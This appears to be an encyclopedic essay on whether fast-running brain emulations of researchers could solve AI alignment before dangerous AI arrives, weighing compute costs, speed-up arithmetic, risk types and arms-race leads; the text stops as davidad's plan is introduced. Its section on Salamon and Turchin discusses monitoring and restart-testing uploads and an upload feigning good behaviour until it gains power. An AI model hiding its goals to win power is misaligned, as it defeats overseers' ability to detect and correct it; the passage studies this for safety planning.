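# Would Faster-Running Emulated Researchers Solve AI Alignment Before Building Dangerous AI?

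## Emulated researchers and what running them faster means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software, in enough detail that the copy, called an emulation, thinks and behaves as that person would. Neuroscientists discuss the idea as a tool for studying the brain and testing treatments. Writers on AI safety discuss it because an emulated person would think faster on faster hardware. Some of them hope that emulated researchers could fit centuries of study into a lead of a few months and learn how to make advanced AI safe before anyone builds a dangerous one. Others expect the same speed to bring dangerous AI sooner, or doubt that more time would help.

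### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the engineering into scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every section with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron (nerve cell) signals to another. Scanning destroys the tissue, so the person has to be dead. Software then turns the images into a network by tracing each neuron through thousands of sections, marking its synapses and estimating how strongly each one acts, and people correct the software's mistakes. Finally, a computer simulates the network, updating every neuron and synapse in time steps of typically a tenth of a millisecond, using equations for how each cell responds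 to the signals reaching it. A simulated body and surroundings provide sights and sounds and carry out the emulation's movements.

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that engineers could emulate a brain without a theory of how it produces thought. They would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word emulation for a model that reproduces the causal processes inside the brain as well as its outward behaviour. By contrast, a language model trained on somebody's diary would write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. This difference matters for research because researchers have to solve problems that nobody has written about yet.

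### Where the work stands

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or any mammal's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. A human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain anyone has imaged at the necessary resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. When the team released the data, people had fully checked 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells. At 2025 scanning speeds, imaging an entire human brain within a decade would take around 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

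Money and machinery might solve that. The harder problem is getting from structure to function, because a wiring diagram doesn't record how strongly a signal passes at each contact or how the contact changes with learning. In worms and flies, researchers can record the living animal's neurons and adjust the model until it matches. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible, so modellers would have to learn the rules in small animals and assume they also hold in people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a scan and a working model are useless without each other, even if one of them is perfect.

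The most publicised result of 2026 was a recording, released by the startup Eon Systems on 7 March, of a virtual fruit fly that walks, grooms its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The press wrote of uploaded consciousness, but much of a model of this type is not measured from a brain. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?"), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes one that Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley published in 2024. Only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts came from measurement. Other software guessed the chemical that each synapse uses, and every neuron got the same firing threshold and time constants, since nobody can measure these values cell by cell. When the group tested the model's predictions on live flies, some held and some failed.

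Human "digital twin" projects aim at something looser than emulation. Stanford plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project's feasibility is in question. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and his co-authors expect such twins to combine a few detailed maps with circuit statistics and ordinary brain imaging, according to an article on their review, The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. That may be enough for medicine, but it is hard to see how a model built partly from averages would hold one scientist's particular knowledge and habits of thought, which are the reason to emulate a researcher.

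### Faster minds and more minds

The speed-up factor of a working emulation is how many times faster it thinks than a biological human. Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, and calendar time is time in the outside world, where laboratories, rivals and governments operate. At a factor of 1,000, the emulation experiences 1,000 years in one calendar year and almost three years in one day. If a colleague outside takes an hour to answer a message, the emulation waits about six weeks.

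In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this sort of ability speed superintelligence and defines it as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He gives the example of an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. By this definition, a speed superintelligence need not have any thoughts that a person with enough time could not have.

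Software can also be copied. A thousand copies at ordinary speed do as many hours of thinking per day as one emulation at 1,000 times that speed, but they can't finish every task as quickly. Suppose a safety project needs a ten-stage proof, in which each stage takes a year of thought and depends on the result of the one before. It also needs a check of 1,000 unrelated failure cases, which take a day each, and a test on a new AI model, which takes a month to train on a cluster of chips. One researcher at 1,000 times human speed finishes the proof in under four days and the cases in one. A thousand copies at human speed also finish the cases in one day, but they need ten years for the proof because they have to do the stages in order. They could try many routes to each stage at once, which helps if the difficulty lies in picking the right route. Training the model takes a month either way,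 which the fast researcher experiences as 82 years.

Research is serial when its steps depend on one another, as in a proof, and parallel when it can be divided among many people or copies, as in checking separate cases. Extra copies shorten only parallel work, while running the researchers faster shortens both kinds. Neither extra copies nor speed shortens a wait for something in the outside world.

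### What speed costs

An emulation that thinks 1,000 times faster does the same calculations in a thousandth of the time, so it needs about 1,000 times the computing power. The total depends on how much biological detail a faithful copy requires, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running one human brain in real time range from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. AI Impacts (2015), a group that collects forecasting evidence, notes that participants in the roadmap's workshop found three levels most plausible: 10¹⁸ for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of the electrical behaviour of each part of each cell, and 10²⁵ for one that adds the cell's chemistry.

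For comparison, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the research group Epoch AI's January estimate that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, judging by the cluster figures in Zanichelli and colleagues, so the total was roughly 1.5 × 10²² operations a second.

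| Level of detail | Operations per second at human speed | At 1,000 times human speed | Emulations at 1,000 times that the early-2026 world total could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 15 |
| Electrical behaviour within cells | 10²² | 10²⁵ | about 1/700 of one |
| Cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ | about 1/700,000 of one |

These estimates are rough. The roadmap's own inputs for spiking neurons (10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each, a thousand steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, not the printed 10¹⁸, which would cut the fifteen emulations to one or two. No one controls all the world's compute, either. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five companies held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, so an average one among them could have run two fast emulations at the level that needs the least compute, but only by using all its chips. *Global AI compute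 capacity doubles every seven months (2026)*, a summary of Epoch's data, puts the doubling time at six to eight months. If that growth continued, which is very uncertain, the world would have enough chips for one emulation of the 10²² kind at 1,000 times human speed about five and a half years after the January estimate.

Better methods could also reduce the computation needed. Zanichelli and colleagues think that a human emulation with five compartments per neuron would fit on a cluster like xAI's Colossus, at around 10²⁰ operations a second, and that updating synapses only when a signal arrives could reduce the computation by a further factor of about 100. But their estimate omits the slow changes in synapses that store long-term memories. An emulation built to that specification could not form new long-term memories, so it would forget every result and make a poor researcher at any speed.

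Raw arithmetic is only one constraint on emulation speed. The largest simulation in the survey, a network of 86 billion much simplified neurons that Lu and colleagues ran on some 14,000 graphics processors, was 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Running 1,000 times faster than a real brain would require at least a 65,000-fold improvement. The difficulty is largely in moving data between chips. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has tripled, while the bandwidth of connections between chips has grown by a factor of 1.4. A project can run more copies by adding machines, but to run one mind faster, it must speed up communication between the machines running that mind.

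The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about this. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, or "ems", he expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed over a range of at least a million times above and below human speed. The brain consists of very many slow parts working at once, so engineers can divide its neurons among more processors and have each processor update its share more often. In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he adds that beyond some top speed, perhaps a million times human, each further 1% of speed would add more than 1% to the cost, and that percentage would grow without limit as the speed approached a maximum.

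Signal delays limit how much faster than a brain an emulation could run. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, and electronic circuits carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. That ratio is the maximum speedup if the hardware is the size of a brain, but today's hardware for such a task would fill a building. A machine 170 metres long, a thousand times the length of a brain, would have a maximum a thousand times lower, or roughly 1,000 compared with the fastest fibres. So a speedup of 1,000 seems physically possible even for machines that large, though close to the limit, and a speedup of a million would need very compact ones.

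Hanson expects most ems to settle within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. To control a physical body naturally at that speed, an em would need one about a millimetre tall, and at that size gravity would seem weak and wind strong. A tenth of a second of the em's experience, roughly a human reaction time, would take a tenth of a millisecond of calendar time, in which light travels only 30 kilometres. Two such researchers in different cities could therefore write to each other but not comfortably talk.

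If cost is proportional to speed, one emulation running at 1,000 times human speed needs the same processing power as 1,000 copies at human speed, but less memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a post on Hanson's reasoning, points out that doubling an emulation's speed doubles the computing it needs but leaves its memory about the same, while each separate copy has to store its own brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that storing one brain takes 8,000 terabytes in the spiking model, so a thousand diverging copies would need eight million terabytes. On Hanson's assumptions, then, a project with plenty of serial work would do better to buy speed than more copies.

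### Two bodies of work

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably do what their makers intend. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems more powerful. Dangerous AI here means AI that is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and not aligned, whether engineers designed it from scratch or made it by heavily altering an emulation. The definition includes altered emulations because emulations are software that can be edited, and one edited for performance may no longer want what the original person wanted. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected partial progress toward emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying a particular person's brain.

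Would fast emulated researchers finish enough alignment research before somebody finishes the capabilities research that dangerous AI requires? Each body of work contains some thinking, which speeds up, and some waiting on machines, experiments and other people, which doesn't. If the thinking comes to W subjective years, the waiting to E calendar years and the speed-up factor is s, the calendar time is

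T = W/s + E

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment needs 50 years of thought and one of waiting, while dangerous AI needs 20 years of thought and three of waiting. At human speed, dangerous AI arrives after 23 years and alignment after 51. At 1,000 times human speed, alignment arrives after about one year and dangerous AI after about three. If the waiting times were swapped, dangerous AI would arrive first at either speed. With a large enough speed-up, thinking takes almost no time, so whichever needs less waiting arrives first.

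The formula treats all thinking as serial, but copies would shorten any part they can divide among themselves. It also assumes that the emulations think equally fast on both sides and that somebody does the capabilities work as soon as it becomes possible, though a project far enough ahead of its rivals could choose not to do it.

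## The view that speed cancels out because dangerous work speeds up too

Software that can run an alignment researcher at 1,000 times human speed can run an AI engineer at the same speed. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that if human researchers can design artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the board), then "simulated humans can design AGI faster". She concludes that a world with emulations would not last, because its researchers would either build AGI or somehow stop AI research for good.

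Emulations also offer a way to build dangerous AI that has no equivalent in safety research. Experimenters could alter an emulated brain or its education, test the result, and copy the best-performing version onto all their hardware. Salamon compares this to evolution, which also worked by trying variations. Someone who wanted a more capable mind and cared little about its motives could modify a working emulation instead of starting from scratch.

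In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines the extreme case, a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. He writes that it would only rescale time, and nobody would observe a different outcome. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2013) reasons similarly about progress in general in *How useful is “Progress”?*. He argues that faster progress changes when humanity reaches an outcome but not which outcome it reaches, so it does little good unless there is a reason to hurry. By this reasoning, anyone who expects dangerous AI to arrive before alignment is solved when emulations run at human speed should expect the same at any speed.

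### Two clocks

Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs 40 years of work and dangerous AI needs 30. These invented numbers describe the situation that worries people, in which dangerous AI arrives ten years before anyone knows how to make it safe. If every researcher ran at 1,000 times human speed, and assuming for now that all the work is thinking, alignment would take 14.6 days and dangerous AI about 11. Dangerous AI would still come first, by less than four days.

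These events all happen within about two weeks of calendar time, but in the emulated researchers' subjective time, dangerous AI still arrives in year 30 and alignment is solved in year 40. The researchers gain no thinking time before the danger arrives, because the people whose work creates it have sped up just as much.

To find out what would change the order, let A be the years alignment needs at human speed and D the years dangerous AI needs. Let S_A and S_D be the number of times faster each kind of research goes once emulations do it. Alignment then takes A/S_A calendar years and dangerous AI takes D/S_D, so alignment comes first when A/S_A is smaller than D/S_D, or

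S_A / S_D > A / D

In the example, A/D is 40/30, so alignment research has to speed up at least a third more than capabilities research does. If both speed up equally, the left side is 1, whether the factor is 2 or a million. If alignment needed fewer years than dangerous AI, it would come first at human speed, and an equal speed-up would not change the order.

### Amdahl's law

Research also includes waiting, which does not speed up. Let f be the share of a project's time, at human speed, that goes on thinking, and s the speed-up factor of the emulations. Out of each year of work, the waiting part, 1 − f, stays as long as it was, while the thinking part shrinks to f/s. The project as a whole therefore goes faster by a factor of

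1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. It is the earlier formula T = W/s + E, written with shares of the work instead of years.

Suppose thinking makes up 90 per cent of alignment research and half of capabilities research. At 1,000 times human speed, alignment research goes about 9.9 times faster and capabilities research about 2 times faster. The ratio is close to 5, well above the required 40/30. Alignment then takes about 4 years and dangerous AI about 15, so alignment is solved first. Both groups of emulations think at the same speed, but the safety researchers finish sooner because they spend less time waiting.

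This result depends little on the factor of 1,000. With these shares, alignment is solved before dangerous AI is built once researchers think about 1.9 times faster than people do, and going from 100 times human speed to 1,000 brings alignment forward by only four months. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting, so alignment can speed up by a factor of at most 10 and dangerous AI by at most 2.

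If thinking makes up the same share of both kinds of research, dangerous AI still arrives first, as it would without the speed-up. With a share of 90 per cent, dangerous AI arrives after about 3 years and alignment is solved after about 4. With a share of half, they take 15 and 20 years. For alignment to come first, thinking must make up a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research. The table gives the smallest share that would be enough, again assuming that alignment would take 40 years and dangerous AI 30 without the speed-up, and that thinking becomes 1,000 times faster.

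| Thinking as a share of capabilities research | Dangerous AI arrives after | Alignment comes first if thinking exceeds this share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 years | 62.5% |
| 80% | 6 years | 85% |
| 90% | 3 years | 92.5% |
| 99% | 4 months | 99.3% |

The margin narrows as capabilities research comes closer to pure thought. In the bottom row, alignment researchers who needed even one four-month experiment would finish too late.

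The shares could change. A researcher who experiences a month-long training run as 82 years of waiting has a strong reason to design a smaller test or work out the likely answer on paper. Emulations would look for such substitutes in both kinds of research, and nobody knows which kind would offer more.

The date at which emulations arrive matters because ordinary research continues in the meantime. If they arrive in year 20, alignment has 20 years of work left and dangerous AI has 10, so alignment research has to go twice as fast as capabilities research instead of a third faster. With shares of 90 and 50 per cent, alignment would still finish first. If emulations arrived after about year 27 and a half, dangerous AI would come first, because the remaining capabilities work would involve too little waiting to delay it until alignment was solved.

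### Whether better minds help alignment more

Bostrom gives a reason to expect the shares to differ. He asks how cognitive enhancement, such as raising human intelligence by genetic selection, would affect the control problem, his name for the problem of keeping a machine much smarter than people from acting against their interests. He notes that most of his remarks also apply to non-biological ways of making people think more effectively.

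He starts from the same worry about cancellation. Cleverer researchers would bring forward the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, leaving fewer years to prepare. But if there are fewer years only because intellectual work goes faster, the same amount of work on the control problem still gets done before the explosion, so the effect so far is neutral. Losing calendar time would do harm if people had to learn from experience, but he doubts they could here, since nobody can experience an intelligence explosion until it is too late.

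He then gives two reasons why it may be better than neutral. Progress on the control problem may depend more on exceptional ability than progress on AI does, because trial and error can contribute little to it, while experiments will probably play a large part in developing AI or emulation. More capable people are also more likely to have the foresight to see that the control problem needs solving.

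The reasoning about intelligence applies only partly to speed. The claim about experiments carries over directly. If alignment research involves few experiments and AI development many, then f is larger for alignment, as the condition requires. The claim about exceptional ability instead favors AI development. Bostrom suggests that time replaces cleverness less well in work on the control problem than in some other tasks, and a fast emulation has more time than the person it copies but is no cleverer. If he is right, fast emulations of today's researchers would gain more in AI development, where long effort can make up for a missing insight, than in alignment.

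Bostrom published the book in 2014, before large language models. Much alignment research since then has consisted of experiments on these models, so the small role he gave to experiments is now open to dispute.

The point about foresight depends on who gets emulated, since running a careless person 1,000 times faster does not make that person careful. Salamon suggests that emulations might still think further ahead, because they could expect to live indefinitely and, having already gone through one radical technological change, might take the next one more seriously. This is a guess, since nobody has been in that situation, and it applies as much to emulated AI engineers as to emulated safety researchers. If it is true of both, the main effect would be that engineers agree to slow down, rather than that alignment research speeds up.

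### Dangers that arrive by the calendar

Emulation speeds up thought but not wars, epidemics, asteroids or elections. The benefit of speed therefore does not cancel out for any danger whose timing is independent of how fast researchers think.

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, and it adds up for as long as the situation lasts. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet runs a state risk, and so does a planet that asteroids might hit. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it ends when the transition is over. Its size depends on how well people have prepared, and usually not on how long the transition takes; running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and says there is no general presumption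 for or against delay with such risks.

The difference matters even when emulations speed up alignment and dangerous AI equally. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each calendar year carries a 1 per cent chance of a war that destroys civilisation. Over the 30 years to dangerous AI at human speed, the chance of such a war is about 26 per cent. Over the 11 days at 1,000 times human speed, it is about 0.03 per cent. The step risk from AI is the same, because dangerous AI still arrives before alignment is solved, but humanity avoids nearly all of the risk from war.

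The value of the time saved depends on the size of today's state risks, which Bostrom thinks are low. If technology stayed at its present level, he considers an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) very unlikely within a decade, whereas ten more years of preparation could make a real difference to the risk from the transition to superintelligence. On that view, the time saved is worth little.

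*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book, reports that Kenzi Amodei disagrees. Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars and have found no civilisation spreading among them, so there must be a step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation that almost nobody gets past. If that step lies in our future, it is probably not AI taking over, since an AI that seized its planet and expanded into space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. Some other danger, perhaps one that nobody has identified, would then be greater than it looks and likely to strike before advanced AI arrives. This is a reason to hurry only if the hard step is still ahead, and humanity passed it long ago if it was, for example, the origin of life.

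Some routes to dangerous AI also depend on calendar time. A rival without emulations works at human speed and still needs its 30 years, so S_D is 1, and an alignment team of emulations finishes within 15 days. The same holds where the danger comes from cheaper chips. Salamon quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke, the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, those 18 months would last 1,500 years, so computers would seem to improve very slowly. But this helps only while chip factories limit progress, because emulated engineers would also think about chip design and how to do more with existing chips.

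Faster research can do harm when protections take a fixed amount of calendar time to develop. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. People might learn to avoid war, but only over generations, through experience and smaller disasters. Smarter scientists would make matters worse by bringing the weapon forward without speeding up that learning. AI safety is partly like this if it depends on laws or treaties. Suppose that governments need a year to agree on rules for using alignment methods, while building dangerous AI takes only thinking. If researchers running at 1,000 times human speed build it by day 11, it arrives about a year before the rules. At human speed the same work would take about 30 years, so the year needed to agree on rules would hardly matter.

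### Growth and the time of perils

Economists have studied the related question of whether faster growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely over the whole of the future. In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), Christiano describes an optimistic argument he often hears, that more progress should be expected to help because progress has historically gone together with a better ability to cope with challenges.

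*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why an acceleration that favours no sector of the economy lowers the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk per year in the short run. First, a faster society spends less time at each level of technology, so it faces less state risk. Second, richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. If governments act on that willingness, risk rises and then falls as wealth grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and acceleration brings the safer period forward. The 2025 version of the paper adds that stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists, and that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

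In an earlier solo paper, Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous stretch a "time of perils", when a society can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. But he allows that if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly, catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable at any speed.

Fast emulated researchers would have a similar effect to this kind of acceleration, since they would move a society through each level of technology in less calendar time. That reduces the risks of staying at a level. It does not reduce the danger of moving to the next one unless the society is better prepared when it gets there, and the result depends on greater wealth leading to greater safety. One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum thread on Aschenbrenner's paper, doubts that it would, because fear of falling behind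 or of conquest can lead a country to fund dangerous technology however rich it is. This objection is serious for emulations, which could intensify a race between projects at least as easily as they could make everyone rich. The model describes how one society divides its spending between consumption and safety, so it is a weak guide to a race between rivals.

### Speeding up one technology and not another

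If speeding up both kinds of work equally doesn't change which finishes first, the remaining hope is to speed up alignment more than dangerous work. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of nature or of other technologies. In the two-clock model, it means raising S_A/S_D. A project that ran its alignment researchers at 1,000 times human speed and its AI engineers at 10 times would finish alignment in 15 days and dangerous AI in 3 years, even if all the work were thinking. This would matter only if every other project also held back or lacked the means to build dangerous AI.

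Bostrom also answers the common objection that such steering is futile because somebody will eventually develop anything that can be developed. He argues that even if this is true, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and what already exists. If both alignment and powerful AI arrive, the result can be good or disastrous depending on which came first.

It is hard to sort technologies into safe and dangerous ones. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives several examples on which well-informed people disagree. A missile shield protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments power over them. In the 2002 paper that introduced the term "differential technological development", Bostrom counted superintelligence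 among the technologies worth promoting early because it could help against other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He recommends that independent evaluators regularly check whether a line of work still counts as safe.

Alignment research has the same ambiguity. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a more useful system attracts money for building stronger ones. In such cases, work meant to raise S_A also raises S_D.

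Work on emulation could speed up dangerous AI even before anyone has emulated a brain. Bostrom calls two technologies coupled when developing one tends to lead to the other, and he fears that emulation is coupled to neuromorphic AI. On the way to an emulation, engineers would gather a mass of anatomical data and build much better models of cortical circuits. AI researchers have borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour before, for artificial neurons and for reinforcement learning (training by reward). They could use these partial results to build neuromorphic AI before emulation is finished. Bostrom argues that even if emulation would be the best form of machine intelligence to reach first, a push for it could produce the worst one, because there is reason to believe that neuromorphic AI would be worse than the AI that engineers would otherwise have built.

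Even a smaller leak would matter in the two-clock model. Suppose emulations arrive in year 15, and thinking again makes up 90 per cent of alignment work and half of capabilities work. Alignment then has 25 years of work left and dangerous AI has 15, so alignment finishes in about 2.5 years and dangerous AI in about 7.5. But if the research that led to emulation also taught AI developers enough to cut their total from 30 years to 20, they have only 5 years of work left, and dangerous AI arrives about a week before alignment.

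Successful emulation would also leave a second transition, from emulations to AI designed from scratch, which Bostrom thinks would ultimately be more powerful. *Superintelligence 27* summarises his reasons for thinking this step could be safer than going straight from human researchers to AI. Emulations would already be numerous and fast when the new AI appeared, so the change would be less explosive, and the AI would probably be easier to control because the gap in ability between it and its controllers would be smaller. But humanity would face the risks of two transitions instead of one. On balance, Bostrom thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that it is unclear whether the two together are safer than one.

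## The view that a short lead becomes centuries of safety research

In the two-clock model, emulation speeds up every researcher alike. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman instead consider a world in which one project has emulations while its rivals still work at human speed. In the talk on their joint work, Salamon uses the atomic bomb as an example of an arms race and says the United States was four years ahead of the runner-up. She reckons that if a project with a similar lead reached emulation first and had enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, its four years would become 4,000 years in which to design careful safety measures. At 100 times human speed, they would become 400 years.

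A project needs a lead of T = W/s + E, where W is the years of thought required at human speed, s is how many times faster than a human the project runs, and E is the time spent waiting. If alignment took 1,000 years of thought and six months of waiting, a project running at 1,000 times human speed would need to be a year and a half ahead. At human speed it would need to be about 1,000 years ahead, and no project ever has that large a lead.

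Running emulations faster also makes caution less of a disadvantage in an arms race. Salamon notes that developers in such a race have a reason to sacrifice safety to move faster, since each month they spend on safety brings their rivals a month closer. Fast emulations would do 82 years of work in that month, so the leader could do a great deal of safety research and still be ahead.

### Why Salamon trusts emulated people

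A fast AI system designed from scratch would also do centuries of thinking during a short lead, but its makers could not be sure that it wanted to make AI safe. Salamon prefers emulations because they are copies of people, with human values and fairly well-known behaviour. She concedes that this has a bad side, which she illustrates with a picture of marching soldiers.

A project can prepare for emulations before the technology exists because people are familiar. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon points out that existing psychology would help a project choose whom to emulate and design the institutions they would work in. She suggests using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests also do what the designer wants. Nobody can prepare in this way for an AI whose motives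 are unknown until someone has built it.

Emulations could also supervise the less humanlike AI that comes after them. A human cannot keep up with an AI that makes a thousand decisions in the time it takes to read one report, but an emulation running as fast as the AI could, and many copies could share the work. Salamon adds that fast emulations would have more thinking time per unit of computing power, so they would tend to rely more on theoretical understanding and less on brute force when designing AI. In an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. This is weak evidence because the participants were few and already interested in the subject.

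Some of Salamon's proposals go further and treat the researcher as a program. A project could save a copy of an emulation at a moment of peak productivity and return to it whenever the emulation's mood changed. It could also test a person's reaction to a situation repeatedly, restarting them each time, until it knew which role to trust them with. Salamon compares such a system to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and accepts that moral objections might prevent it. A dictator could use the same method to keep an emulation's goals from changing. Restarting would also erase whatever the researcher had learned since the copy was saved, so they would have to relearn it from notes.

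In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a working draft that cites Salamon and Shulman, Turchin suggests emulating, or "uploading", someone trained in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety who does not mind having copies. He thinks an upload would find it hard to make itself rapidly more intelligent, because a brain is a huge, untidy program that does not fit into its own working memory. He also lists many human failings as drawbacks, including hunger for power, unstable moods and resentment at feeling enslaved. He expects testing to expose such problems in time to correct them. Hunger for power would be the hardest to find, because an ambitious upload has reason to behave well until it has power. But testers could stage the same temptation many times for an upload that remembers none of the earlier attempts.

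Salamon regards both today's world and a world of emulations, however trustworthy, as temporary. In her view, history ends in one of four lasting conditions: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion that people control, or one that they don't. She thinks passing through emulation probably makes a good ending more likely. Because their world wouldn't last, the emulations would have to use their 4,000 years to finish a method for building safe AI or find a way to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI.

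She is least certain that emulation can come before AGI, and she shares Bostrom's worry that progress towards it would also help neuromorphic AI. Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, were less worried. According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a summary of the foundation's workshop that year, they concluded that emulation research might not help AI research much, because engineers could reproduce what neurons do at a low level without learning the algorithms behind intelligence. That depends on how much a scan shows. The more it leaves out, the more modellers have to work out about how the brain computes, and the more they learn that AI developers could use.

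### What the 4,000 years depend on

At 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead gives a project 4,000 subjective years of research only if its rivals stay at human speed for all four years. Once a second project has fast emulations, the argument that speed cancels out applies again. The lead also counts only from the day the emulations start work. A project that is four years ahead in AI and spends three of those years finishing its emulations has 1,000 subjective years left, and it could lose those too if its technology is stolen or leaked.

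Salamon makes the argument conditional on there being "in fact a lot of hardware". One person working for 4,000 years would also accomplish less than a research community working for 4,000 years, because members of a community find one another's mistakes. With a fixed amount of compute, a project has to choose between a faster team and a larger one. If the cost of an emulation is proportional to its speed, as Hanson expects, a four-year lead gives a team of 100 researchers the following amounts of time.

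| Emulations the project's compute could run at human speed | Speed-up factor for a team of 100 | Subjective years in a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The least demanding plausible level of detail takes 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that level, all the world's AI chips in early 2026 could have run about 15,000 emulations at human speed, which would have given the team 600 years. The chips of an average company among the five largest owners would have given it about 85 years. If a faithful copy takes 10²² operations a second, all the world's chips could have run only one emulation at human speed, though growth in chip production would ease this limit.

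The project also has to spend the time on safety. Its owners may want the emulations to work on products instead, and the emulations may change their minds about what the work is for. Nobody knows whether one person's goals or sanity would survive four thousand years.

The calculation also assumes that thinking is the bottleneck. However fast the emulations think, only about 48 month-long training runs fit one after another into four calendar years. The emulations could run several experiments at once, but they could not base a design on a result they did not yet have. A four-year lead is enough if alignment needs a few dozen successive runs, but extra thinking cannot make up the difference if it needs hundreds.

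Turchin doubts that results would grow in proportion to speed. He estimates that running an upload 1,000 times faster would improve its performance by roughly log(1,000), but does not give the base. With natural logarithms that is about sevenfold, which would make a four-year lead worth about 28 years of ordinary work. He counts this as an advantage, because people could still understand and control an upload that had gained so little. A logarithm suits work in which each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress, but not a long proof whose steps are all within the researcher's ability, since a researcher at 1,000 times human speed would finish that in a thousandth of the time.

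### davidad's plan

Interest in the strategy revived in 2023. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), earlier discussions had generally assumed that emulation was a long way off, while nobody could say when AGI would come. When many people began to expect AGI sooner, some asked whether a determined effort could also speed up emulation. The institute, a non-profit that supports new technologies, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire that May to discuss it. The organisers thought the strategy could work only if AGI was not about to arrive, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and that effort did not create other dangers.

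One speaker was David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), then a researcher at Oxford. He presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

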